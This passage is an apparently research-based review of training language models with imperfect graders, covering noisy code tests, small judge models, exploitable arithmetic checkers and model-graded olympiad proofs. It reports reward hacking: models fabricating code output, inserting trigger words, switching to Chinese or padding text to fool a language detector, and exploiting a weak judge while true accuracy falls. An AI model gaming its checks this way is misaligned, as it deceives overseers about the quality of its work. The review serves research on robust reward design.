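Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short Python programs. Each program's reward was the share of three tests it passed, so a program that passed two earned partial credit. The researchers corrupted the test results used for training in different ways, then scored the trained model using the correct results. The table shows the best score that Qwen3 8B reached on 90 validation problems, from a starting score of 0.487.

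| Grader during training | Runs | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct test results | 4 | 0.900 |
| 10% chance of reversing all results in a group of programs | 6 | 0.891 |
| 10% chance of reversing one test for the whole group | 2 | 0.893 |
| 10% chance of reversing all results for one program | 2 | 0.864 |
| 10% chance of reversing each result separately | 2 | 0.854 |
| 30-billion-parameter judge | 1 | 0.871 |
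| 4-billion-parameter judge | 1 | 0.704 |

The widely quoted tolerance for noise comes from experiments that reversed the grades of whole groups. Late in training, the average score was within one percentage point of clean training at noise rates up to 20%, and about two points lower at 30%. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the loss at that rate could be larger than one point.

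Reversing a whole group's grades is an unusually harmless kind of noise. It turns every advantage into its opposite, so at 20% noise the average signal still points in the right direction, at 60% of its full strength. Errors that affected programs separately did more damage at the same rate, although few runs support that comparison. The researchers also redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so the policy could not learn to cause them.

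The smaller judge made errors that the policy might learn to cause. It accepted over 90% of the test results it should have accepted, but also many it should have rejected. The true score peaked at step 39 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's reward kept rising. Because there was only one run per judge, this does not show which property of the judge was responsible.

In the arithmetic experiments mentioned earlier, Egashira and colleagues deliberately chose which errors the checker would make, and learning stalled when it accepted close answers. With a 10% tolerance, for example, the checker accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6 when the correct answer is 79.637. Accepting errors in only one direction let fewer wrong answers through at first, but training went worse, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate.

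The researchers also made the checker accept any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly added it to sound reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the model wrote code it could not run and made up the output, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. By contrast, rejecting every answer written in English only delayed progress. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other added repetitive words that confused the language detector.

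Using a perfect checker at one step in ten largely prevented the stall, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step.

### Proof-writing models trained on model grades

Proofs are a harder test, because no program can check an ordinary written proof. In November 2025, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a grader and a proof writer together. The grader gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The process had five parts:

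1. Experts marked a sample of model-written proofs on this scale.
2. The grader learned to predict their marks. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its mark and the expert's.
3. A second model checked the grader's explanations. Otherwise, the grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark for an invented reason.
4. The proof writer trained on the grader's marks. It also had to assess its own proof.
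5. The researchers retrained the grader on the writer's new proofs, whose mistakes were harder to find.

The second model's checks raised the average quality of the grader's explanations from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grader's marks stayed the same. The second model both supplied the reward for better explanations and measured the improvement, so this result is weaker evidence than a fresh set of expert marks would be.

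The writer's reward, apart from a formatting check, was

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is the grader's mark for the proof, $s'$ is the writer's own mark, and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment. A near miss with a mark of 0.5 earns up to 0.62 if the writer admits the flaw and at most 0.50 if it claims that the proof is perfect. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. The writer therefore gains from noticing a flaw and gains more from repairing it.

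For new proofs, Shao and colleagues ran the grader many times and had the second model check the reported flaws. Each proof received the lowest mark supported by enough confirmed reports, or a 1 if no run found a real flaw. They discarded disputed proofs or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human marking in the last two rounds. They report good agreement with experts but give no figure. Discarding disputed proofs may have removed many near misses.

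The best evidence comes from experts' marks on the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. These results also depended on a large search, with 64 initial proofs per problem, 64 gradings of each and up to 16 rounds of revision. The study shows that model grades can be good enough to train a proof writer, but it didn't test a writer trained on a worse grader, so it doesn't establish how good the grades have to be.

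Later projects simplified the method. *QED-Nano* used the small model GPT-OSS-20B as its judge because a slow judge delays training. The project also left out problems that the starting model never solved or solved at least 70% of the time. Such problems tend to produce groups with identical rewards, which is what went wrong when Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded only the decision.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with much the same reward as DeepSeekMath-V2, but without the part for self-assessment. They kept only problems the starting model had solved in one to three of four attempts. A jury of three models from other companies gave the trained model 180 out of 210 points on 30 test problems, and the starting model 162. Each model also checked and revised its own proofs, so better checking may account for part of the gain.

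A system that combined three versions of the model scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 olympiad, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Official graders gave it full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The system's own graders and the outside jury agreed with the official marks on the four complete proofs but were too generous to the two weak ones, so both gave totals of about 32.

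The system guarded against this with a strict rule for ending its search. Two versions of the model each graded a proof eight times. Moshkov and colleagues compared several pass marks on 300 proofs, using the jury's marks as the reference.

| Perfect marks needed | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| All 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |

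They chose the last rule because a false acceptance ends the search with a bad proof, while a wrongly rejected proof can still be revised. The jury gave a 6 to one of the 25 proofs that got 16 perfect marks, and a 0 to another. The proof that got a 0 relied on an invalid symmetry argument that went undetected in all 16 gradings.

### Why some runs worked and others failed

The overall error rate explains little of the difference. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of test results, their models scored about one point lower or nearly five points lower, depending on which errors occurred together. In all the failures, models reliably earned undeserved marks through a habit that was easier to learn than improving the work, such as adding reasons, mentioning the right topic or writing fake code.

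The proof graders may have been harder to exploit because of what they reward. A rubric that mostly gives points for including particular content rewards longer answers. A proof grader looks for flaws, so extra text adds places to find them and does not fill in a missing step. The grader can still miss a well-hidden error, and the model writing the proofs could in principle learn to produce such errors. Retraining the grader on that model's latest proofs, as DeepSeek did, is a defence against this, though Moshkov and colleagues got good results without describing any such retraining.

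The comparison is limited because the proof-writing models were mostly far larger than the models trained in the failed experiments, and their developers had more reason to publish successes. The experiments that changed only the grader are better evidence of cause and effect, but they involved small models and mostly simple tasks. No study here trained the same proof-writing model with and without half marks for near misses, so it is still unknown how much, if at all, the 0.5 score in DeepSeek's scale helps training.
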